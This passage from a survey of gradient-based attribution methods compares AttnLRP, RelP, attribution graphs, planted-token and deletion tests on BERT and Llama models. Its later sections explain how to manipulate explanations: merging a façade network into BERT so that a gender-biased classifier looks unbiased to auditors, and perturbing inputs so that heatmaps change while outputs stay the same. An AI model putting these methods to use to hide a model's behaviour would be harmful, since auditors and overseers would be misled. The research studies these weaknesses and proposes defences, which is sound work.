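Gradient times input is barely better than chance here, and both modified backward passes do much better. The gap between the last two rows may not be due to the softmax alone. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), Ali and colleagues' original implementation used LRP rules only in the attention blocks and left the activation functions in the MLP blocks unchanged.

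You et al. reached a different ranking on BERT. When they compared the weights with the effect of masking one token at a time, holding attention constant gave a correlation of 0.52 on the treebank, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB the two were nearly equal (0.26 and 0.25). Switching individual layers from one rule to the other showed that constant attention helped most in the middle and later layers. When many tokens were removed in sequence, constant attention was behind AttnLRP on the treebank (0.79 against 0.83) but ahead on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36), although the paper says that it lags in this test.

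These results don't contradict Achtibat and colleagues' directly, as the models and the tests differ. The best rule may simply depend on both.

You and colleagues also object that the weights from AttnLRP depend on how a programmer writes the function. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$ is 24. If the program multiplies the first two numbers first, the half rule gives them 6 each and the third 12. If it starts with the last two, the weights are 12, 6 and 6. Two small attention networks computed the same function and differed only in the order of multiplication, but the correlation between their weights was 0.79. A gradient can't have this problem, because it depends only on the function. Gradient times input gives 24 to all three numbers in either case, and setting any of them to zero lowers the product by 24.

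### Frozen factors and large replacements

The strongest evidence that frozen factors can help with prediction comes from activation patching. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) kept the formula of attribution patching but computed the gradient with attention weights, normalisation factors and parts of the activation functions held constant, and with the half rule for gates. They compared the estimated effects with the exact ones on 100 pairs of prompts that differ in which of two people gives something to the other.

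For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with the modified ones. The modified gradients also did better across the other seven models, which had up to 7 billion parameters. This is the opposite of what happened at $(3.3,4)$, plausibly because of the size of the change. Swapping two names replaces a vector with a quite different one, and the correct slope at the starting point may not give a good estimate over that distance.

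The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers. A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size, and all the prompts came from three sentence templates. Still, the method needs no more passes than attribution patching. In a separate test on verb agreement, it identified the relevant parts of a small model about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) later used the same rules to search for the parts of language models that carry out particular tasks.

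### Attribution graphs

The most elaborate use of frozen factors is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They wanted to follow a prediction through a language model's intermediate steps, not just assign weights to its input tokens. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. It consists of millions of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable topic or word.

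For a given prompt, the method holds the attention weights and normalisation factors constant and adds the substitute's errors back in as fixed numbers. Each active feature, input token and output logit becomes a node. The connection weight between two features is the earlier one's activation times the derivative of the later one's input, computed with no gradient flowing through the frozen parts. The connection weight from a token's embedding is likewise gradient times input in the frozen network. A feature's incoming weights add up exactly to its input before it applies its threshold.

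Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, because both agree with the original at one point and diverge from it further away. The comparison is a little generous to the frozen model, since a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at that point, whereas freezing a normalisation factor can give the wrong slope even there, as it does at $(3,4)$.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the divergence by making the same changes inside the frozen model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, and they suspect the missing normalisation factors are the cause. They held attention constant in both models, so the results don't include errors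 from frozen attention. In another test, they switched off features one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect, so the graphs are a good guide to which connections matter.

Frozen attention causes a more basic problem. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attends to that word. The model probably does so because "Aunt" comes before it, just as "Aunt" comes before the word being predicted. The first "Aunt" affects the answer through the attention weights, so the graph can't show its role, just as the second token in the earlier example got a weight of zero. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about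 the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

An ordinary gradient includes the path through the attention weights, but that path can contribute very little when almost all the attention is already on one token, such as "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining the matching scores separately. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so it can be divided among pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

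## Tests of whether the weights find the tokens a model uses

Explanations of the same prediction can disagree completely. Bastings and colleagues used four methods to compute token weights for a BERT classifier's prediction on a film-review sentence. The name "eastwood" had the highest weight by gradient norm, the lowest by gradient times input and by LIME, and a middling one by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names in reviews could take this sentence as evidence for or against that, depending on the method.

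Deciding between the methods requires knowing which tokens the classifier used, and nobody knows this for an ordinary text. Bastings and colleagues therefore added tokens whose role they knew.

### Tokens planted to decide the label

They started from three English datasets with two classes each: single sentences from the sentiment treebank, about 20 tokens long on average; IMDB reviews, about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. To each dataset they added artificial examples, which made it 20% larger. An artificial example is a real text with invented tokens inserted at random positions. These tokens alone determine its label, by one of three rules:

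- Single token: "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" mean the same as before, but only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the class.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts that classifiers pick up from real data. For example, when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the rest of the text, and the "3" would mean nothing by itself. For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also put a single invented token into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. Otherwise a classifier could have learned to treat any text with a strange token as a special case.

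Two checks establish that the planted tokens are the right answer. First, a classifier trained on the mixed data must label new artificial texts almost perfectly, which shows that it learned the rule. Accuracy was at least 99.7% on every set. Second, a classifier of the same design trained only on the original data must do no better than chance on those texts, which rules out the possibility that other words reveal the label. Its accuracy was 50%. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, so the classifiers must also have learned sentiment and toxicity.

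The main measure is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens that the rule needs (one or two). It is the share of the $k$ highest-weighted tokens that are planted ones, averaged over the texts. The table shows it for the L2 gradient norm, gradient times input and LIME with 3,000 altered copies of each text:

| Texts and rule | BERT: norm | BERT: gradient times input | BERT: LIME | LSTM: norm | LSTM: gradient times input | LSTM: LIME |
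|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentences, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Sentences, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reviews, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Reviews, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
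| Comments, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Comments, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly every planted token, but gradient times input missed about half of them or more on most sets. The results were mostly reversed on the LSTM, where gradient times input was perfect on single tokens but fell to 0.35 on the token-in-context rule in long reviews. A method that succeeds on the simplest rule can therefore do poorly on the next simplest, even with the same kind of model and the same texts.

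The norm scored close to 0.5 on all six two-token sets with the LSTM. This could happen if it found one of the two tokens in almost every text and missed the other. The mean rank, which is how far down the list one has to go to find both tokens, is consistent with this. For the Wikipedia comments, it was 13 with the ordered pair and 26 with the token in context.

### Why the two models gave opposite results

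Bastings and colleagues suggest that the skip connections in BERT make its gradients less noisy, but BERT and the LSTM also differ in depth, pre-training and normalisation, and the experiment doesn't separate these. The failure of gradient times input on BERT needs a different explanation, and the cancellation in LayerNorm is a plausible one. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine BERT sets, with either 100 or 1,000 steps, as expected if rescaling the input changes nothing. With the mask token as the baseline and the logit as the score, the precision of integrated gradients rose to between 0.47 and 0.99. With the padding token as the baseline, it was as low as 0.14.

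The scoring also favours a norm over signed weights. The test ranks signed weights from most in favour of the prediction to most against it, so a planted token with a large weight of the wrong sign lands at the bottom of the list, whereas a norm would put it at the top. In addition, the planted tokens both determine the label and would change it if altered. In ordinary text, a word can contribute nothing and still have the largest gradient, as "so" did in "so good". The test doesn't show whether a norm would mislead people about such words.

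The way the gradient was reduced to a single score per token mattered as much as the choice of method. On BERT, the signed mean scored between 0.34 and 0.46, while the norm of the same gradient scored 0.87 or more. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used the signed mean to search for single-token shortcuts, reported an accuracy of only 12–13%.

They therefore recommend the L2 norm over more complex methods only to someone who uses BERT and wonders whether a simple combination of tokens decides the label. They tested only English texts and two kinds of model, with one trained copy and one run each. They warn that other shortcuts or model sizes may give different results.

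### A shortcut nobody planted

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, used the gradient norm to look for patterns across many texts. They represented each text by the norms of its five highest-weighted tokens and clustered similar texts. They first tested this on a set of sentences, 227 of which contained planted pairs of tokens. One of the three resulting clusters contained all 227 of these sentences and no others.

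The next test used 2,500 IMDB reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative. A search for patterns such as "4 / 10" found numeric ratings in 245 of them. One of five clusters of reviews had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top terms. In this cluster, 98% of the reviews contained a rating, and the cluster held half of all the reviews with ratings. Most of the other reviews with ratings had at most one digit among their five top tokens.

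The missing half of the reviews with ratings is difficult to interpret. BERT may have ignored the rating in those reviews, perhaps because the text was scathing enough without it, or it may have used the rating and the norm missed it. With planted tokens, one would know which. Still, the cluster is very unlikely to have formed unless the norm carried information about the model. Clustering with the norm also worked much better than clustering by BERT's summary vector of each text. That vector had separated the planted texts perfectly, but only 12% of the reviews in its best cluster of real reviews had ratings, barely more than the 10% in the whole sample.

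### Deleting tokens

Planting tokens requires retraining the model, so it can't test explanations of a model already in use. Most studies have instead relied on a stand-in for the right answer. Bastings and colleagues list human judgements, changes in the predicted probability, simpler models and, in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), the model's internal representations. Studies using these stand-ins recommended different methods.

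Human judgement is the weakest of these tests because it measures how plausible the weights look to a reader. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to rank up to 20 words per text by their importance to the label, then scored explanations of three fine-tuned language models by their agreement with these lists. For one positive product review, the list starts with "best", "great" and "gift". Two people who ranked the words in 100 texts per dataset agreed with GPT-4.1 nearly as well as with each other. The lists are therefore a good record of what readers expect, but they contain no information about the three models.

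A deletion test, such as the one Achtibat and colleagues ran on Llama 2, removes tokens in order of weight, highest first, and measures how fast the model's score or probability for its original prediction falls. A faster fall means a better ranking. The opposite test keeps only the highest-weighted tokens and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. In ERASER, a benchmark from 2020, the first test is called comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency, and variants of them are still the most common tests in the field.

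Removing tokens cumulatively can reveal the importance of tokens that seem not to matter when removed one at a time. For example, the saturated unit from earlier outputs 1 as long as at least one of "great" and "wonderful" is present. If "film" adds another 0.1 to the score, deleting single words makes "film" look like the only word that matters. In a cumulative test, the order "film", "great", "wonderful" gives scores of 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0, and the order "great", "wonderful", "film" gives 1.1, 1.1, 0.1 and 0. The second order has the lower average (0.58 against 0.78), so the test correctly ranks it higher.

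Both tests use only the order of the weights. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani et al., 2026) also uses infidelity, which depends on their size as well. Infidelity is the squared difference between the sum of the changed tokens' weights and the true drop in score, averaged over random changes to the input. If the changes set tokens to zero and the weights are gradient times input, infidelity is the average squared remainder of the tangent model.

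For "not good", the removals are "not", "good" and both. The true drops are −4, −2 and −2, and gradient times input predicts −4, −2 and −6. Its infidelity is $(0+0+16)/3=5.3$. Weights of −2.67 for "not" and −0.67 for "good" would lower it to 1.8, the minimum possible, although they predict the wrong drop for all three removals. Infidelity favours weights fitted to the same kind of change it tests, and LIME computes its weights in roughly this way.

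### Texts unlike any the model has seen

The standard objection to deletion tests is that a text with words removed is unlike the texts the model was trained on. Huang and Chan (2026) write in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the model's predictions for such texts may not follow the same reasoning as its prediction for the full sentence. A drop in probability could mean that the deleted words mattered, or only that the input no longer resembled the training texts.

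There is evidence that this happens. When Bastings and colleagues ran LIME on BERT, its precision depended on which token replaced a removed word. For the token-in-context rule in short sentences, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. They suspect this is because the unknown-word token occurred in fine-tuning and the mask token did not. Huang and Chan's results contain a stranger sign of the same problem. One of their scores divides the shift in a language model's predictions after some tokens are removed by the shift after all of them are removed. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, this score averaged between 1.6 and 2.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the method, which means that removing some of the words generally changed the predictions more than removing all of them.

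One remedy is to retrain the model on texts with the tokens removed, so that such texts are no longer unusual for it. Studies along these lines with LSTMs, cited by Bastings and colleagues, concluded that the best method depends on the task. But the retrained model may learn to use words that the original ignored. Another remedy, used by ReAGent, is to replace words with plausible alternatives from a second language model. This keeps the text fluent, but the replacements can introduce new evidence.

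Deletion tests also favour explanation methods that work by deletion. Huang and Chan point out that Value Zeroing, which sets each token's representation to zero and measures the effect, should in theory be unbeatable at a test that measures changes in probability after zeroing. They count how often the model's answer flips instead, which weakens this advantage. (It is an expensive advantage in any case. Value Zeroing took 45 seconds per film review on Llama-3.1-8B, and gradient times input took 0.63.)

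### How random weights can win

In 2024, Zhao and Shan introduced a softer version of the tests that avoids all-or-nothing choices about which tokens to remove. It rescales the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its weight $s_i$; otherwise it sets the embedding to zero. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's predictions for the original text and for this thinned-out one, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. The sufficiency score is

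$$\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta)}{\Delta_0},$$

which is 1 if the predictions stay the same and 0 if the kept tokens are no better than nothing. The removal score reverses the probabilities, so that high-weighted tokens tend to disappear, and equals $\Delta/\Delta_0$.

Huang and Chan noticed that the number of tokens kept depends on the average weight. A method with generally higher weights keeps more of the text, and a fuller text naturally preserves the prediction better. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was large:

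| Token weights | Words kept on average | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers beat every method except Huang and Chan's, which kept the second-largest number of words. Any earlier comparison that used the uncorrected scores has this problem.

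Huang and Chan's correction raises all the weights of a text to the same power, which preserves their order. They choose the power so that every method keeps the same expected share of the tokens. For example, weights of 0.64 and 0.16 keep 40% of the tokens on average, and their square roots, 0.8 and 0.4, keep 60%. They then repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

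After the correction, random weights came last in sufficiency. Averaged over five datasets, they scored 0.427 on Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.504 for gradient times input and 0.500 for the plain gradient. But the methods beat random weights only when more than half of the words stayed in the text. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

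Gradients do less well on the removal scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient times input and the plain gradient both averaged 0.878, compared with 0.779 for random weights. On Mistral-7B, random weights (0.499) did slightly better than gradient times input (0.493) and the plain gradient (0.490).

Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with the gradient at the attention layer's output, had the best average removal score on both models. This result is somewhat suspect because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses separately for each model and dataset, using the same scores they report. On Llama-3.1-8B, its lead also comes entirely from BoolQ, the dataset with the implausibly large values. Without BoolQ, its average is 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), last-layer attention (0.567) and another gradient-based method, DeepLIFT (0.552).

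### Comparisons on current language models

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran the two classic tests on Llama-3.1-8B with three tasks: completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage, and classifying film reviews. They replaced the embeddings of the chosen tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token. The figures below are the area under the curve when only the top tokens stay, minus the area when the top tokens go, so higher is better:

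| Token weights | Facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The two simple gradient methods were close to random here, except that gradient times input was somewhat useful on the passages. Even attention weights did better. Jantsch and colleagues' own method did best. It is a modified backward pass from the same family as AttnLRP and uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. It divides the credit between the content that a layer passes on and the gates and attention weights that control the flow.

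Jantsch and colleagues write that other models reproduce the same ordering of methods, but their tables show exceptions. On film reviews with Llama 2, the plain gradient scored 8.7 and gradient times input scored −18.5, far below the −1.2 for random weights. Mean attention scored highest, at 31.9, compared with 26.3 for the new method. On facts with Qwen3-4B, another method, DePass, scored 20.5 and the new method 15.8. The new method's score on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B is 30.2 in the main comparison but 38.3 in an appendix with the same settings, so small gaps between methods in the table mean little.

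Jantsch and colleagues' results conflict more seriously with Huang and Chan's, which come from the same Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and measuring how often the answer flipped. On BoolQ, which is also a reading task, the plain gradient and gradient times input both scored 0.296, and only DeepLIFT matched them. Last-layer attention scored 0.239, hardly better than random at 0.229. Gradients were therefore among the best methods and attention was nearly useless, the reverse of what Jantsch and colleagues found on passages. The tasks differ in the kind of answer, Huang and Chan count flips while Jantsch and colleagues measure probabilities, and "plain gradient" may not refer to the same reduction in both papers. Nobody has yet varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters. The two papers agree better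 on film reviews, where Huang and Chan too found that deleting tokens by plain gradient flipped slightly fewer answers than deleting them at random (0.168 against 0.177).

Shilpika and colleagues compared gradient times input with their own method and four others on six smaller models, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Their score for a prompt token is the logarithm of

$$\frac{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt with the token unknown})}.$$

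The denominator is the average result of putting each vocabulary token in that position, weighted by how likely the token is in the context. This answers the objection about strange inputs better than zeroing does, because unlikely replacements get little weight, but it takes far more computation than a gradient. In the reported results, the score was better than the other methods or close to them in most cases on four measures: infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion curve. But the comparison covers only seven prompts, some of which the researchers had altered to be confusing or deceptive, so it can't support a general ranking of the methods.

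### Two measures, two winners

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, come closer to a test with a known answer. They inserted copies of the sentence "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic word problems and had language models solve the problems step by step. An explanation of the final answer should give weight to the original sentences and none to the inserted ones. They also ran a deletion test on the same problems, replacing whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens.

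On Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, integrated gradients covered 58% of the real sentences, while a simple perturbation method, which replaces one sentence at a time and measures the drop in probability, covered 23%. But the perturbation method did slightly better in the deletion test (0.195 against 0.204, where lower is better). On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, perturbation did better on both measures, and integrated gradients covered only 16% of the real sentences.

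Part of the disagreement comes from how Walker and Ewetz define coverage. A real sentence counts as covered only if its share of the total weight is between half and one and a half times an equal share. With three real sentences, that is between 17% and 50%. An explanation that gives them 70%, 20% and 10% puts no weight on the distractors but covers only one of the three sentences. The measure assumes the model used every real sentence about equally, and no check like those of Bastings and colleagues confirms that it did.

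The experiment tested CAGE, Walker and Ewetz's own addition to existing methods, which redistributes the weight that falls on the model's own earlier words. If half of the answer's weight falls on an earlier step, CAGE passes that half on to the sentences that step drew on. CAGE sets negative weights to zero, because otherwise they could cancel or grow as they pass along the chain. It improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, and deletion scores in all 20. The gains in coverage were large for perturbation, from 23% to 43% on Qwen 3 8B, but coverage for integrated gradients stayed at 58%.

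## Unstable and manipulated gradients

Two classifiers can give every text the same probabilities and still have very different token weights. Someone who trains a classifier can exploit this to hide what the classifier relies on. Some instability in the weights also arises without an attacker.

### Adding one function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this with a short piece of algebra. Take a classifier with logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ and add the same differentiable function $g(x)$ of the input to all of them. The softmax then gives

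$$\frac{e^{z_i+g}}{\sum_je^{z_j+g}}=\frac{e^g\,e^{z_i}}{e^g\sum_je^{z_j}}=p_i.$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit $z_i$ leaves all probabilities unchanged, so no test of the predictions can detect it. But the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla z_i+\nabla g$, which is arbitrary because $g$ is.

To see this in the "not good" example, give the toy classifier two logits, $a(1-2n)$ for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and then add $g=3a+4n$ to both:

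| | Original | With $g$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for "positive" and "negative" | −2, 0 | 8, 10 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Gradient of the positive logit at "not" | (0, −4) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient of the positive logit at "good" | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of the difference at "not" | (0, −4) | (0, −4) |
| Gradient of the difference at "good" | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

In the altered logit, "not" has no influence and "good" counts in favour of "positive". Erasing words doesn't reveal the problem if one measures the same logit, because setting "not" to zero leaves it at exactly 8, even though the probability of "positive" rises to 0.881. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests measure probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

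The shift cancels in a difference of two logits and does not affect probabilities, log-probabilities, log-odds or the cross-entropy loss. A two-class classifier with a single logit and a sigmoid is not vulnerable to it either, because the probability determines that logit.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image network. In the altered network, heatmaps based on a logit highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of the class, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

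Training doesn't rule out such a $g$ even when nobody tampers with the network, because adding the same function to every logit leaves the usual loss unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit gradients nevertheless tend to look sensible because $e^{z_i}$ is a rough, unnormalised estimate of how common an input is within class $i$. The gradient of $z_i$ would then point towards more typical members of the class. They trained some image networks with a penalty that improved this estimate and others with a penalty that worsened it. Deleting the pixels with the lowest weights reduced accuracy least when the weights came from networks with better estimates, and most when they came from networks with worse ones.

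The ranking was the same when all these gradients were used to explain one ordinary network. That network's own gradients did worse than those from the improved networks. This fits the hypothesis, but it is odd, because a gradient from another network can't contain information about the ordinary network's peculiarities. The improved networks' gradients may have done better by showing where the object was in the picture.

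Logit gradients often work well in practice, although Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using them. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests image models, found that gradient methods located the relevant region better with logits than with probabilities, although their results varied considerably between the two. For text classifiers with several classes, a difference of logits seems the safest choice, because it avoids the shift and its gradient doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes confident.

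### Identical scores on every text

Taking a difference of logits cancels only changes that all logits share. Two classifiers can still give the same probabilities for every real text but have different gradients there, because real texts are isolated points in the embedding space. If the probabilities matched at every point of the space, their gradients would have to match too.

Suppose the toy vocabulary contains only "not", "so", "good" and "bad", so that $n$ is always 0 or 1. Change the score to

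$$S'=a(1-2n)-4n(1-n).$$

The new term is zero for every actual text, but its derivative at $n=1$ is 4, which cancels the −4 at "not" in "not good". The score's gradient at "not" is now zero, and so is the probability's, even though replacing "not" with "so" still raises the score from −2 to 2.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a related result for data that lie on a smooth surface. A function on the surface can be extended to the surrounding space with any derivatives in the directions perpendicular to the surface. If the data are isolated points, the derivatives can be chosen freely in every direction.

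The extra term doesn't have to be exactly zero on real inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret add $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss, which changes its value by at most $\varepsilon$ but its derivative by up to $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the derivative by up to 10. An attacker can therefore mislead someone who relies on gradients by adding a function whose values are nearly constant but whose slopes are steep.

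### A façade for BERT

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small transformer that they call a façade model. It receives the same text as the classifier and is trained to place a large share of its gradient on chosen tokens while keeping its predictions as close to uniform as possible. Adding its outputs to the classifier's barely changes the predictions, but the façade's gradients dominate the combined gradient.

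Wang and colleagues also merged the two networks into one by concatenating their embeddings and placing both sets of weights in larger matrices, with zeros wherever the networks would otherwise mix. The merged model is the same size as BERT-large and runs with BERT-large's standard code. Shuffling rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros would make the merge hard to detect.

They tried this on BERT classifiers for film-review sentiment, for whether one sentence follows from another, and for whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician, as well as on a question-answering model. One façade drew attention to the first word. The table shows accuracy and how often the first word had the highest weight, in percent. The gradient column uses the absolute value of gradient times input, computed from the loss:

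| Task | Accuracy before → after | First word on top, gradient | First word on top, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 92.7 → 92.8 | 8.3 → 99.5 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Sentence pairs | 90.7 → 90.5 | 0.6 → 98.3 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 77.0 → 77.0 | 0.5 → 49.0 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Surgeon or physician | 95.9 → 95.5 | 5.8 → 97.4 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

On the sentiment task, the merged model gave the same label as the original for 99% of the sentences. A second façade made stop words such as "the" and "of" look important. It worked nearly as well as the first, but lowered the question-answering model's accuracy by 3.6 points. SmoothGrad was about as easy to manipulate as the plain gradient. The method also worked on an LSTM, where the first word's share of top places rose from 2% to 81%.

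The logit shift doesn't affect the loss, so it doesn't explain these results. The façade's logits must differ slightly from each other and change steeply, much like the sine wave.

Wang and colleagues say integrated gradients are resilient because models with equal predictions on all inputs get equal weights. The plain gradient has that property too if "all inputs" includes every point of the embedding space, so this can't be the whole reason. Completeness explains the resilience better, because it requires the façade's contributions to the weights to add up to the small difference between its outputs at the two ends of the path. The façade therefore can't give one token a large weight unless others offset it. The protection has limits. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of the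 sentiment examples, but in only 5.6% of the sentence pairs.

Manipulated gradients could hide a classifier's bias from an auditor. For the biographies task, Wang and colleagues had made the training data heavily biased by gender. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" had 15% more weight than the average token before the merger and 56% less afterwards, although the bias remained. The façade was taken from the sentiment task without retraining, so an attacker could attach the same one to many classifiers.

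Methods that only run the model on changed texts, such as LIME, are not affected by misleading gradients, but they have their own weaknesses. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a model discriminated on real data but appeared harmless in LIME's explanations. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. No one seems to have published a repeat of their experiment on a current text-only language model.

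Gradients can also differ between models that nobody manipulated. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models with similar accuracy relied on different features, as measured by plain gradients and three other methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if two words usually occur together, one model may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate model mostly on the second, so a faithful ranking has to differ between them. This is a reason not to generalise from one trained model, but it isn't a fault in the gradient, because the models themselves differ.

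### Curvature and small changes to the input

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered the input rather than the model. They changed pictures slightly so that the heatmap matched a target they chose while the network's output stayed almost the same. For example, a picture of a dog could get the heatmap of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 random images. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals and kept their class, and the output typically changed by about 0.001.

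Their theorem explains how this is possible. Consider the surface of all inputs with the same score. The gradient is always perpendicular to it, so moving along the surface can turn the gradient without changing the score. Let $n$ be the gradient divided by its length. For a network with softplus units, and as long as the gradient doesn't come too close to zero,

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0).$$

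Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's strongest curvature nearby, $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

The level sets of the score $u^2+v^2$ are circles, whose curvature is one divided by the radius. On a circle of radius 0.01, a quarter turn covers a distance of only 0.0157 but rotates the gradient by 90 degrees. The unit gradient $n$ changes by 1.41, and the bound, which is the path length times the curvature, is 1.57. In the ReLU limit, the bound becomes infinite.

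The remedy that follows from the formula is to smooth the ReLUs. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the ReLU network for predictions but compute the heatmap on a copy with softplus units and $\beta$ of about 1. This recovered the original heatmaps on the altered pictures, and new attacks aimed directly at the smoothed version were less successful. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but it needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, while the softplus version needs one forward and one backward pass. However, softplus changes the function being explained. At an input of zero, for instance, the ReLU returns 0 and the softplus with $\beta=1$ returns 0.69. The weights therefore describe a different function from the one that makes the predictions, so a heatmap that is harder to manipulate is not necessarily more faithful.

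More recently, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulated explanation maps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, while again preserving its predictions. The attack on inputs doesn't transfer directly to text, where edits can't be arbitrarily small. But removing even an apparently unimportant word can rearrange the weights.

### Removing the words that seem not to matter

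Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced a test called input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. It weights each word by gradient times input for the predicted class's probability, deletes the word with the lowest weight, then recomputes the weights and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones the prediction depends on.

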